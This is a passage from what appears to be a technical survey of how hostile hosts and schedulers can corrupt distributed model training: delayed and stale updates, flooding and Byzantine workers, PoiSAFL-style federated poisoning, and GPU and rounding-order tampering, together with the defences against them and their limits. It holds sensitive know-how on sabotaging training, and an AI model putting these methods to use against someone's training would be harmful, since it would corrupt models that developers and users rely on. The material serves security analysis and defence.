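Most large-scale training was still synchronous in December 2025, as Maranjyan noted, so a late worker would usually only hold up the others. Attacks that rely on delays matter more in federated learning and reinforcement learning, and perhaps one day in pretraining.

In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy on its own examples and sends the result to a server. In synchronous training the server waits for every selected client, while in asynchronous training it updates the model whenever a result arrives. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PoiSAFL*, studied a compromise called semi-asynchronous training, in which the server combines whatever results arrive within a fixed period. In their main experiments an update could be up to six rounds old, a limit they chose rather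 than measured in a working system. Each client controls its own delay because it decides when to upload.

Developers of large language models sometimes divide a model's layers into stages and place each stage on different GPUs, which is called pipeline parallelism. With synchronous updates, some GPUs sit idle while the pipeline empties and refills. Asynchronous versions avoid this idle time by using slightly old gradients. In the original scheme, PipeDream, the delay differs between stages, and earlier work found that this raised the validation loss by more than 0.2 at 16 stages. In a later scheme, PipeDream-2BW, every gradient is exactly one step late.

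Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, used the later scheme to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and its final loss matched that of synchronous training. The result depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. In a smaller model of 360 million parameters, one step of delay raised the validation loss from 2.612 to 2.890 with AdamW, long the standard choice, but only from 2.578 to 2.590 with a newer optimizer called Muon. The large run also used a correction. If u is the change that the optimizer computes at each step, the parameters x become

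x_{t+1} = x_t − 2u_{t−1} + u_{t−2}

This method applies the late update and adds the difference between it and the previous update, as a guess at how the current update would differ from the late one.

Zmushko and colleagues write that few people use this kind of training because most believe that stale gradients make it unstable. It also gives a hostile host little control over how stale the gradients are, because the schedule fixes the delay at one step. A host that slows one stage should slow the whole pipeline without making any gradient older.

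Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and a learner adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Answers vary greatly in length, and a synchronous system has to wait for the longest. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an asynchronous alternative in which machines keep generating answers with their own copies of the model while the learner updates the current version. Staleness has a slightly different meaning here, because the learner computes its gradient on the current model but uses answers that an older version wrote.

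How stale the answers get, measured in model updates, depends on the system. *DORA* (2026) presents a system that limits staleness to three updates. Answers that were one update old were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems need longer answers, so the model is more likely to change while a machine is still writing one. In *GAC* (2026), a common training method called GRPO collapsed at a staleness of 32 unless the researchers corrected for it. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that the largest stable learning rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to staleness.

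If the developer rents the generating machines, their host can delay the answers. If the developer has chosen the highest stable learning rate for a staleness of 4 and the host raises the staleness to 32, the rate will be eight times too high by that rule. A hard limit on staleness prevents this, but it may let the host influence what the model learns from. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that ranking answers by staleness may reject a disproportionate number of hard problems. A host might do this deliberately by delaying answers to certain problems until the learner discards them. Both attacks are inferences from how these systems work, not demonstrations.

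### Delaying an update and writing a false one

A Byzantine worker may send anything. Otsuka and colleagues assume that it also has access to everything the honest workers compute. An attacker who only delays updates is limited to gradients that honest workers produced.

Suppose training minimises x²/2 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the model is at x = 0.01. A Byzantine worker can send a gradient of −100 and move the model to x = 10.01. If an attacker can only delay gradients, and the oldest one he has kept was computed at x = 1, he can move the model only to x = −0.09. But he may be able to delay every worker, whereas defences against Byzantine workers assume that some minimum share of the work is honest.

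Delayed updates are also harder to recognise as an attack, because each is a correct gradient from a legitimate worker. In the attack that collects many gradients computed from the same old parameters, the gradients resemble one another, so a filter that looks for outliers might reject a fresh gradient and accept the stale ones.

A Byzantine worker can make other workers' updates stale without tampering with the network, because staleness is measured in updates, not seconds. If it sends 1,000 updates while an honest worker computes one gradient, that gradient is 1,000 updates old when it arrives. Otsuka and colleagues call this a flooding attack.

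### How stale updates give cover to false ones

Many defences against Byzantine workers look for updates that differ from the rest. This works best when honest updates are similar, which is often not the case in asynchronous training.

Suppose a model has a single parameter whose best value is 0, its last three versions were 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and local training halves the distance to 0. In a synchronous round, all honest clients start from 0.2 and return roughly 0.1, so a malicious client that returns 0.35 stands out. If the honest clients instead start from different versions, they return roughly 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.35 falls within their range.

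Pang and colleagues saw the same effect in a real network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They plotted the updates that the server received in one round without any attack. The updates were much more scattered in semi-asynchronous training than in synchronous training, even though the clients held similar data.

Their attack, also called PoiSAFL, exploits this. The attacker trains models that misclassify pictures, but adjusts them until they look no stranger than the most outdated update the server would expect from an honest client. The attacker controls some of the clients and sees their data, but doesn't see the honest clients' models or know which defence the server uses. Pang and colleagues also tested maximum staleness values of 3, 6 and 9 rounds, and the attack did more damage as the maximum rose.

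### Why the number of uploads matters

The malicious clients in PoiSAFL take part in every round and never send anything late, because the attacker has enough computing power to produce their models faster than the quickest honest client can train.

In the main experiments, 12 of the 60 clients were malicious. Honest clients needed between one and six units of time to train, and the server combined updates after every unit, so the fastest clients took part in every round and the slowest in every sixth. The attacker controlled one client from the fastest group and 11 others chosen at random. Assuming ten clients at each of the six speeds, these 12 would have sent about 22% of all updates at their normal speeds. Uploading in every round, alongside an average of only 19 honest clients, would raise their share to about 39%.

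A common precaution, weighting each update in inverse proportion to its staleness, makes this worse. An update six rounds old then counts a sixth as much as one that is one round old, while the malicious clients' updates always get full weight. With the same assumptions about speed, malicious clients making up a fifth of all clients would have just over half of the total weight.

Pang and colleagues also gave the attacker the slowest 20% of clients, and found that two simple attacks did more harm in semi-asynchronous than in fully asynchronous training. They attribute this to slow clients getting more turns when the server combines many updates in each round. But they ran both kinds of training for the same number of rounds, and a fully asynchronous round contains only one update, so some of the difference probably comes from counting rounds instead of updates.

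### The accuracy that PoiSAFL cost

Pang and colleagues tested eight defences. Some compare updates with each other, while others use trusted data on the server to check a model's errors or how confident its predictions are. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with data spread evenly over the clients and an attack during the last 50 of 250 rounds. Losses are in percentage points, averaged over three runs, and the third column gives the most damaging of six older attacks.

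| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Loss from the best older attack | Loss from PoiSAFL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of each parameter | 78.0% | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| Mean without the extremes | 77.5% | 18.1 | 31.5 |
| Limit on the size of updates | 77.5% | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| FLARE (compares one layer near the output) | 77.2% | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| AFLGuard (compares updates with one from trusted data) | 77.5% | 7.7 | 14.1 |
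| LFR (checks loss or accuracy on trusted data) | 77.2% | 18.7 | 30.1 |
| Efilter (checks confidence on trusted data) | 77.4% | 8.6 | 35.6 |
| Sageflow (checks loss and confidence on trusted data) | 77.2% | 1.1 | 17.2 |

PoiSAFL did substantial damage against every defence, though an older attack did more than twice as much against FLARE. With evenly spread data, PoiSAFL reduced accuracy by 13 to 59 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 11 to 24 points on a traffic-sign dataset. An attacker who knew which defence was in use could drop the precautions that were unnecessary against it, which raised the largest accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 to 68 points.

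The comparison with older attacks favours PoiSAFL, because the malicious clients in those attacks uploaded at whatever speed they had. Pang and colleagues name this as one reason the older attacks did so little damage. In another experiment, they removed each of the three steps that shape PoiSAFL's malicious models, but always kept the fast uploads. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage comes from the content of the malicious uploads and how much from their frequency.

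An attacker who could also delay honest clients should do even better, because the honest clients' updates would become more scattered and less frequent, and both changes help PoiSAFL. The paper didn't test this combination.

### Counting malicious updates instead of malicious workers

Synchronous defences often replace the average of the workers' gradients with something like a median, which a minority of false values can't move far. In asynchronous training, updates arrive one at a time, so there is no set of gradients to take a median of. Some workers also send more updates than others, so *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) limits the share of malicious updates rather than the share of malicious workers.

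Their server stores the latest message from every worker, weighted by the number of updates that worker has sent so far. When a new message arrives, the server does the following:

1. It computes a weighted median of the stored messages.
2. It sorts the messages by their distance from this median.
3. It keeps the closest ones until they make up a share 1 − λ of the total weight, where λ is the largest share of updates that may be malicious.
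4. It uses the weighted average of those messages to change the model.

Suppose one honest worker has sent 50 updates and now reports 1.0, and another has sent 20 and reports 1.1. Three malicious workers have sent 10 each and report −5. The ordinary median is −5 because three of the five workers are malicious. If each worker is weighted by the number of updates it has sent, the median is 1.0, because the malicious workers have sent only 30% of the updates.

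Each worker also sends a running estimate based on all the gradients it has computed, instead of a plain gradient, and corrects that estimate as the model changes. This reduces the random variation between honest workers, which should make it harder for a malicious worker to disguise its updates as normal variation.

The convergence theorem requires a convex loss whose gradients change smoothly, and parameters confined to a bounded region. Malicious workers must have sent less than half of all updates at every point in the run. Each worker's longest delay may be at most K times its shortest, and delays must not depend on the data. The largest part of the remaining error after T updates is then proportional to

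D · √(2σ² + 32D²K²σ_L²) · √(1 + c·m) / √T

Here m is the number of workers, D the width of the region, σ the noise in the gradients and σ_L a measure of how that noise changes from one model to another. The factor c depends on λ and, up to constants, is 0.13 if 10% of updates are malicious, 3.6 at 40% and about 320 at 49%.

The error falls towards zero as training continues, even with malicious workers. Dahan and Levy say no earlier method for asynchronous training achieved this. However, irregular delays can greatly increase the number of updates needed. Where the term with K dominates, a K ten times as large requires a hundred times as many.

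The experiments used small image networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and repeated each run three times. In one setting, 8 of 17 workers were malicious and sent 30 or 40% of the updates. The weighted rules consistently gave higher accuracy than the unweighted ones. The theorem doesn't cover these experiments because the networks' losses aren't convex.

### Limiting what a fast worker can do

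Weighting workers by how many updates they send is risky if a malicious worker can send any number. In the example above, the three malicious workers would need to send only 24 updates each to account for more than half of the total. Otsuka and colleagues criticise earlier theory for avoiding this problem by assuming a bound on either the share of malicious updates or the delays. Their method, Throttle, published in September 2026, needs neither bound.

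Throttle divides training into rounds, and a round ends once every client has reported at least once. With n clients, the first update from each client in a round has weight 1/n. Its next ones have weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, where q is a number above 1. However many updates a client sends, its total weight in the round stays below

1/n + 1/(q − 1)

With 25 clients, this limit is 0.14 for q = 11 and 1.04 for q = 2. The first updates from all clients have a total weight of 1, so at q = 2 a single flooding client can have as much weight as everyone's first updates combined. When q is smaller than n, a client's second update has more weight than its first. A higher q protects better but brings training closer to synchronous training.

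The server also passes first updates through a robust rule, such as one that limits how far each may lie from the average of the previous round, and shortens later updates that are too large. At the end of a round, all clients discard unfinished work and restart from the same model. This removes much of the scatter among first updates that PoiSAFL relies on, although neither Otsuka and colleagues nor Dahan and Levy tested their defence against PoiSAFL.

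The convergence theorem doesn't require a convex loss. It assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, that all clients draw from the same data, and that honest gradients are unbiased and never larger than some G. The bound on the squared gradient contains a part that does not shrink with more training, proportional to

G² · b² · θ / (q − 1)²

where b is the number of malicious clients and θ, which is at most 1, is the ratio of rounds to effective steps (updates counted by their weight). Since the squared gradient can't exceed G² anyway, the guarantee means little unless this fraction is well below 1. With five malicious clients and θ close to 1, q must be above 6.

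Otsuka and colleagues simulated 25 clients, five of them malicious, training a network on MNIST. In the flooding tests, the malicious clients sent between a third and 94% of all updates. Throttle stayed accurate under flooding that severely damaged several older methods. Its accuracy was only about 60% against an attack called Empire, in which false updates point opposite to the average honest update. Under the same attack, an older method that collects updates in buffers reached 96.0%, and Dahan and Levy's method reached 94.0%. Both of those methods use momentum, which carries over information from earlier gradients. Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding momentum to Throttle would help, but they haven't tried it.

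### If the host can delay everyone

In 2020, before either method existed, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues objected that Byzantine defences assume a limit on the number of malicious workers, while a host that schedules enclave threads can interfere with most or all workers indefinitely.

The objection still holds against weighted robust aggregation. If delayed updates count as malicious, the host can raise the malicious share above one half. If they count as honest because their content is correct, the host can exceed the limit on delays and make the delays depend on the data. The theorem doesn't apply in either case. A host with a few malicious workers of its own can also raise their share of updates by slowing the other workers. For example, if 5 of 25 equally fast workers are malicious, they send 20% of the updates. If the host slows the honest workers to less than a quarter of their original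 speed, the malicious ones send more than half.

Throttle resists these attacks better, although it was designed to counter flooding rather than hostile scheduling. If the host holds back one client's first update, the other 24 clients can continue, but the weights on their updates shrink quickly. With q = 11, they can move the model by at most about 3.4 full-size steps before the round ends, however long the host waits, so the late gradient can't become very outdated. The attack that uses many gradients from the same parameters is also weaker, because 25 first updates add up to one average step instead of 25 full ones. This protection requires the server to reject gradients from earlier rounds, since the host could also delay the message that tells a client to restart.

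The same rule makes it easy to stop training. A round can't end until every client has reported, so a host that holds back a single client reduces the others' influence to almost nothing. Even at q = 1.5, a client's twentieth repeated update has a weight of only 0.0003. Otsuka and colleagues tested a slow worker, which slept for 100 times its computing time after each gradient, and found little effect on progress per computed gradient. But they used a simple least-squares problem, and a hostile host can delay a client for much longer. If the server gave up on clients after a time limit, the host could exclude honest clients by delaying them past the limit.

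Throttle's guarantee also depends on honest gradients being unbiased. The host can't exclude a client's first minibatch without stalling the round, but it can choose which clients send additional updates and favour those whose minibatches contain many examples of one label. Raising q limits the effect of this choice but makes training closer to synchronous.

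## Changing the order of additions on a GPU

In synchronous training, a hostile scheduler has no stale gradients to hold back. Timing can still affect the result through rounding, because some GPU routines add numbers in whatever order their threads finish. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, influenced such sums by running a second program on the same GPU. This changed the predictions of trained models but not their parameters.

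### A second program on the same GPU

The attacker in this work needs less access than a cloud host has. He runs his own program alongside the victim's and must be able to see which label the model returns, but he does not change the input or the model.

His program multiplies large square matrices. This competes with the victim's work for the GPU, which changes when the victim's threads finish and therefore the order in which they add their numbers. The attacker controls this order only through the size of his matrices, which the researchers varied between 1,000 and 10,000 rows. They know of no tool that shows how a GPU schedules its threads, so the attacker can't calculate the right size and has to search for it:

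1. He picks a matrix size, starts the multiplication and has the model classify the same input 1,000 times.
2. He records how often the model returns the label he wants.
3. He uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the sizes tried so far, to pick a promising next size.
4. After 100 rounds he keeps the best size.

The search takes 100,000 classifications of a single input. Shanmugavelu and colleagues then tested the chosen size on another 1,000 runs.

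### Inputs almost on the decision boundary

Their first target was a linear classifier with 1,000 weights n and an input x of 1,000 numbers. It computes

n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + … + n₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

and answers "positive" if the sum is at least zero. The researchers chose inputs for which the exact sum is zero, so that rounding alone decides the answer. In 1,000 identical runs on an H100 GPU without an attack, the computed sums lay within about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ of zero. When the researchers imposed 1,000 different orders themselves, the sums spread to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ on either side.

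They then moved the inputs away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². With a well-chosen matrix size, the classifier gave the attacker's answer in at least 82.7% of runs. At a distance of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, none of the imposed orders changed the answer any more. Ordinary variation between runs stopped affecting the answer at a much shorter distance, 0.7 × 10⁻⁹.

Some such limit must exist for every sum. If a program adds N terms t₁ to t_N in any order, the result differs from the exact sum by at most about

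(N − 1) · u · (|t₁| + |t₂| + … + |t_N|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the double precision that the paper reports. No order can change the answer for an input whose exact sum is farther from zero than this. The limit in the paper is less certain, because 1,000 numbers have vastly more than 1,000 possible orders, and an untested one might reach a little farther.

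For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the formula gives a bound of the order of 10⁻¹³, but the reported spread is more than 10,000 times larger. Either the inputs were much larger than standard normal values, or some step of the calculation used lower precision.

Inputs this close to a boundary are rare in ordinary use. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, computed 1,024 scores from random matrices using two routines that add in different orders. The same score was highest under both routines in all 10,000 trials. Independent errors of the measured size would have changed which score was highest in 0.17% of trials with one 16-bit number format and 1.36% with another. Yashwanth attributes this to correlated errors, which tend to shift the scores together. The experiment gives only a rough idea of how stable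 real predictions are, because it used random matrices rather than a trained network and compared two fixed routines rather than two thread timings.

### Learning the worst order

Testing thousands of orders for every input is slow, and a harmful order may turn up only once in a thousand runs or less. Shanmugavelu and colleagues therefore also searched for harmful orders directly. They describe an order by a permutation matrix P, a grid of zeros and ones with a single one in each row and column. With the parameters, the input x and its correct label y fixed, they look for the matrices that raise the loss L of the model f the most:

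maximise over P₁, P₂, …: L(f(P₁, P₂, …; x), y)

Each sum whose order can vary has its own matrix. Gradient methods need quantities that change smoothly, so a technique called Gumbel-Softmax replaces the zeros and ones with fractions during the search. Another algorithm then converts the fractions back into a valid order. The researchers run the model with that order and check whether its answer is wrong.

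The researchers present the result as a worst-case estimate. It may be too low, because the search can miss a harmful order, or too high, because the search can find an order that no real GPU would produce. It is also unclear how well the gradients guide the search, since they are computed as if the arithmetic were exact, and in exact arithmetic the order makes no difference. The researchers call the method heuristic, and the main support for it is that in their experiments the second workload never did more damage than the learned orders. They add that someone who knew how the GPU schedules its threads could use the method as an attack.

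### Wrong labels in a citation network

Graph neural networks classify an item partly by adding up information from the items linked to it. PyTorch Geometric, a popular library for these networks, does this with atomic additions by default. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 100 copies of a ten-layer network on Cora, a set of 2,708 scientific publications connected by 5,429 citations, to assign each publication to one of seven topics. They then attacked the predictions for 500 publications. They counted an attack as successful if the second workload produced a wrong label in at least 75% of 1,000 runs.

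They also combined it with adversarial inputs, small deliberate changes to the input that push the model towards a wrong answer. Such changes can leave an input so close to a boundary between labels that rounding determines which label the model gives. The table gives the average number of correct labels out of 500 for some of the settings, where ε sets the size of the change.

| Change to the input | Fixed order | Order varies naturally | Second workload | Learned order |
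| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Random noise, ε = 0.1 | 402 | 402 | 389 | 383 |
| One gradient step (FGSM), ε = 0.01 | 369 | 369 | 369 | 369 |
| One gradient step (FGSM), ε = 0.1 | 340 | 340 | 328 | 321 |
| Several gradient steps (PGD), ε = 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Towards the nearest boundary, ε = 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

With unaltered inputs, the second workload reduced the number of correct labels by two out of 500. The largest drop in any setting was 13 labels, and 8 of the 21 settings had no drop. The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 4.6%, for the setting in the last row. The averages in that row give a drop of 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the correct labels.

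The attack no longer worked when success required a wrong label in 85% of runs instead of 75%. The best matrix size varied erratically from one input to the next, so a single workload would probably not cause all 13 errors at once.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured a second workload's effect on the order of additions by summing lists of a million numbers on another GPU, the GH200. They compared orders with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs of runs without the second workload had values between 0.31 and 0.70. Pairs in which only one run had it had values between 0.32 and 0.73, with two peaks in the distribution instead of one. They conclude that the workload significantly influences the order. Because the two ranges are nearly the same, the workload seems to make some orders more likely without producing very unusual ones.

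The parameters stay as they were throughout, so the model should return to its earlier predictions as soon as the second workload stops.

### How far identical training runs drift apart

A rounding difference during training persists because it changes the parameters, and the next step starts from them. Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 small graph networks from the same starting point on the same data. The only operation that could vary was the one that adds up information from neighbours. After ten epochs, no two networks had the same parameters. They were still the same model for practical purposes, because all reached a similar loss and their outputs differed by about four parts in a million.

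Deep image networks can drift much farther apart. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 100 times for each source of randomness, and kept everything else fixed. They compared the effect of new initial parameters with that of the nondeterministic routines in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations:

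| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test pictures on which two models disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial parameters | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| cuDNN routines only | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

The tiny differences in cuDNN thus had about as much effect as starting from entirely different parameters. To find how small a difference is enough, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In the run they describe, the accuracy of the models with and without the change differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. At the end of training, their accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%. Repeating this with other weights produced roughly as much variation as any other source.

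Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) found larger gaps in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. They trained a large image network 16 times on CIFAR-100, with fixed seeds, the same software and the same type of GPU. Accuracy ranged from 77.3 to 80.2%. Results for single labels varied far more. For camels, the most extreme of the 100 labels, the best run recognised 19 of 21 test pictures and the worst only 8, though each picture counts for almost five percentage points.

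The order of additions is only one possible cause, and the experiment doesn't separate it from the others. Even with fixed seeds, parallel data loading can change the order of the training examples, and timing noise can change the library's choice of algorithm.

On CPUs, the number of threads can change the result of training. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Nondeterministic Impact of CPU Multithreading on Training Deep Learning Systems*, trained five public projects in virtual machines with 1, 2, 6 or 12 threads. With fixed seeds, three projects gave the same test results every time at a given number of threads, but the results could differ between thread counts. In a program that recognises spoken keywords, the loss with one thread and with two was identical in the first step, but in the second it was 2.49720478 with one thread and 2.49720502 with two. At epoch 23 the accuracies were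 92.1% and 83.6%, the largest gap in the study. Such gaps partly reflect temporary fluctuations during training. When the program kept the model that did best on validation data, the largest gap shrank to 2.5 percentage points.

Recent measurements on language models mostly concern models that have finished training. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the same 1.7-billion-parameter model produced different text on two types of GPU in about 58% of calls, but each configuration's accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) attributes differences between repeated runs on the same type of GPU to scheduling and to which requests the server processes together. For training itself, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes runs of post-training, the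 stage after pretraining, that did not match bit for bit even though they shared a base model, a seed and a way of splitting the work between GPUs.

### A different model, but not a chosen one

These experiments show that training is sensitive to tiny changes. An attacker must also be able to choose a change and predict roughly which model it will produce. None of the studies above shows anyone choosing the outcome of training by changing the order of additions.

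An attacker who can disturb the order of additions but not control it has much the same effect as changing the random seed. In the setting of Summers and Dinneen's experiment, the attacker would get another model with about 90% accuracy that makes some different mistakes. The attacker could not predict which mistakes, and the customer might have received the same model without an attack.

The search over matrix sizes doesn't carry over to training. It relies on running a fixed model on the same input 100,000 times and seeing the output. A training program normally processes each minibatch once and then changes the parameters, so a matrix size that has one effect in one step may have a different effect in the next. An attacker outside the program also doesn't see the gradients.

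Suppose an attacker could nevertheless choose the rounding error in every step. The largest average relative difference that Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured in 2024 for a PyTorch operation was about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A run of 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 64 has 273,700 steps. If every gradient were off by that fraction, always in the attacker's preferred direction, the errors would add up to

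273,700 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.4

ordinary steps over the whole run. A paused worker with an old learning rate can take a step 100 times the normal size in a single update.

An attacker could do more with number formats that have fewer digits, because their rounding errors are larger. Yashwanth found relative differences of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ in 16-bit formats, which would add up to the equivalent of 27 to 274 training steps. But the attacker would have to align the errors of millions of parameters in every step, and the matrix size gives him only one number to adjust.

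Because training is unstable, a small change in the order of additions could change the model a lot, but the result is hard to predict. The attacker would generally have to run the training to learn what a particular order produces. Acting later in training would make the outcome easier to predict but weaken the effect, because less can still change. Summers and Dinneen found that noise introduced after 50 of 500 epochs still caused nearly the full variation between models, and that the variation shrank gradually as they introduced the noise later.

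A host with the data and enough computing power could instead train many times and pick one of the resulting models, as Yuan and colleagues suggested for their dropout attack. If accuracy follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, the worst of 100 runs will on average be only about 0.55 points below the mean. The host could do more harm by selecting for errors on one label, since those vary more, as with the camel label in Pham and colleagues' study. The customer might well overlook this, because 83.8% of the 901 researchers and practitioners who answered that study's survey didn't know or weren't sure that software and hardware alone can make identical training runs differ. But the host wouldn't need to interfere with additions, because different random seeds would give it the same choice of models.

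The results on CPU threads suggest a simpler version of the attack. A host decides how many processor cores a virtual machine gets, and for some programs each number leads to its own repeatable model. With a copy of the data, the host could try each number beforehand and pick one. Xiao and colleagues didn't study such an attacker. The host would have only a few models to choose from, and might have no choice if the customer sets the number of threads in the training program.

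### Changing how the processor rounds

An attacker can also interfere more directly, by changing how the processor rounds. Processors have settings that determine whether to round to the nearest number, up, down or towards zero. Intel's older floating-point unit, the x87, also has a setting for precision. Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2022), in *Faulty Point Unit*, found that an SGX enclave could inherit these settings from the untrusted program that calls it. They demonstrated the attack on five of seven software kits for running programs in SGX. The attacker needs only an ordinary user account with access to the enclave program.

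They tested it on a network they had trained outside the enclave to read handwritten digits. The network normally read all 100 test digits correctly. In a version compiled for the x87 unit, reducing the precision to 24 bits lowered accuracy to 4 or 8%, depending on the direction of rounding. In the 8% case, the network read every digit as a 2, and eight of the 100 digits were 2s. The default version uses newer instructions with a fixed precision. Changing the direction of rounding in that version altered the outputs by less than 10⁻¹⁵ on average and didn't change any predictions.

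Low precision alone probably does not explain the collapse, because ordinary 32-bit numbers also have 24 significant bits and neural networks routinely run on them. The network ran in a JavaScript engine inside the enclave, and the setting may have disrupted the engine's other calculations. Most of the affected kits now reset the processor's settings whenever a program enters the enclave.

Like the second workload on a GPU, this attack changed only the predictions of a finished model. However, it lets the attacker make every operation round in the same direction. In training, rounding towards zero would shrink each parameter by about half the gap between neighbouring numbers at every update. For 32-bit numbers, this is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the parameter's value, or about 1% over 273,700 steps. The ordinary gradient steps would probably correct most of this shrinkage.

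## Defences that limit the scheduler

A customer who doesn't control the scheduler can still write the training program so that fewer schedules do harm. An enclave can also help by hiding what a worker is doing or by detecting interruptions. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues discuss both approaches but tested neither, and they conclude that existing defences don't cover every known variant of their attacks. Nobody appears to have tested the training rules below against a hostile scheduler since then. Some enclave defences have been tested against hostile interruptions, but not in a training program.

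### One schedule under several rules

Suppose ten workers train a model and each keeps its own learning rate, as in the attacked PyTorch program. The host combines the attack that uses an old learning rate with the many-thread attack:

1. In epoch 100, it pauses worker A, which has drawn a minibatch with many cats but hasn't yet read the model. A's learning rate is 0.1.
2. The other nine workers train on into the last epoch, when their learning rate is 0.001.
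3. The host stops each of the nine when it draws a minibatch with many cats. It lets all nine read the same model and then write their updates one after another.
4. It wakes A, which reads the current model and writes its update.

The table shows how much of this each rule lets through. The unit is one step at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Rule | Nine updates from the same model | A's update |
| --- | --- | --- |
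| None | 9 | 100 |
| Workers wait for each other after every epoch | 9 | impossible, as training stops after epoch 100 |
| A server holds the learning rate | 9 | 1 |
| Reject updates with a staleness above 20 | 9 | 100 |
| Reject updates with a staleness above 5 | 6 | 100 |
| Divide each update by its delay | 2.8 | 100 |

Nine small updates wouldn't ruin a real model, since the experiments used between 20 and 1,000, but the pattern is the same with more updates.

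The last three rules have no effect on A, because staleness is measured from the moment a worker reads the model, and A reads it just before writing. Its gradient is therefore fresh, although its learning rate is 250 epochs old.

### Keeping the learning rate current

To prevent updates that use an old learning rate, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend a barrier at a coarse interval, such as once per epoch. If the host pauses worker A, the other workers stop at the end of that epoch and never reach the next learning-rate reduction. The host can then only delay training, which it could do anyway. Two barriers would be enough for this, one before each reduction, and the original Hogwild! analysis already included such a wait. The paper reports no measurement of the slowdown, but it should be small because workers wait for the slowest one once per epoch instead of at every step.

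A barrier alone may not stop the attack in a program that tolerates failed workers. If the program drops worker A and lets the others continue, the host can wake A after the last reduction and carry out the attack as before. The program must therefore reject updates from any worker it has dropped. This is harder in shared memory, where a thread can write to the model without going through a server.

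The many-thread attack still works with a barrier, but the host has to collect all its biased minibatches within one epoch. With minibatches of 32, this is easy at a bias of 28%, because each worker draws several such minibatches per epoch. At a bias of 40%, even the smallest experiment, with 25 threads, would need about 2,900 workers.

The learning rate can also be stored on the parameter server. Workers then send unscaled gradients, and the server multiplies them by the current rate. The host can't make that rate stale without pausing the server, which stops all training.

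This protection weakens when several servers each hold part of the model and keep their own learning rate. If the host pauses one server while the others continue, that server may later apply the old rate to its share of the parameters. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to future work. Systems without a server, in which workers exchange updates directly, also remain exposed.

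On a shared-memory machine, moving the learning rate into a shared variable isn't enough, because the host could pause a worker after it reads 0.1 and before it writes its update. The worker has to check that the epoch hasn't changed when it applies the update, as in the epoch rule from the 2018 theory.

### Limits on staleness

*Stay Fresh* (2018), a method for faster training that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues discuss, restarts a worker's current step if other workers have made more than P updates during that step. Restarting does not change an old learning rate. It can help against the many-thread attack if the host coordinates more than P threads, because successive updates in the burst have staleness 0, 1, 2 and so on, and only the first P + 1 get through.

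Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that P, the staleness limit, would need careful tuning, but a good value may not exist. When n honest workers run at equal speed, each update arrives after n − 1 others, so a limit below n − 1 discards honest updates. But a host with n workers can't produce a burst with a staleness above n − 1, so a limit high enough to keep the honest updates also allows the whole attack. The customer would get much the same protection by using fewer workers.

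A limit on how far the model has moved since the worker read it, as in Picky SGD, looks more promising. Near the optimum, 100 ordinary gradients of equal length move the model by only about 10 lengths. If gradients from lopsided minibatches have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, they move it that far in about 27 updates, and the rule would reject most of the remaining 73. This is only a calculation, and the limit doesn't help against A, because the parameters haven't moved since A read them.

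As with delayed answers in reinforcement learning, the host can exploit any rule that discards late work. Suppose a restarted worker draws a new minibatch. The host can delay every worker whose minibatch of 32 contains fewer than four cats until the rule discards its work. This would discard 60% of the minibatches, and the rest would average about 15% cats instead of 10%. The host could do this throughout training, with fresh gradients and current learning rates. A worker should therefore keep its minibatch when it restarts.

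### Dividing an update by its delay

Instead of rejecting late updates, a server can give them less weight. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Heavy-Tailed Optimization*, do this for workers that take several local steps before they send the server a proposed change Δ. If the server handles one worker at a time, the new parameters are

x_t = x_{t−1} + (η / p) · Δ

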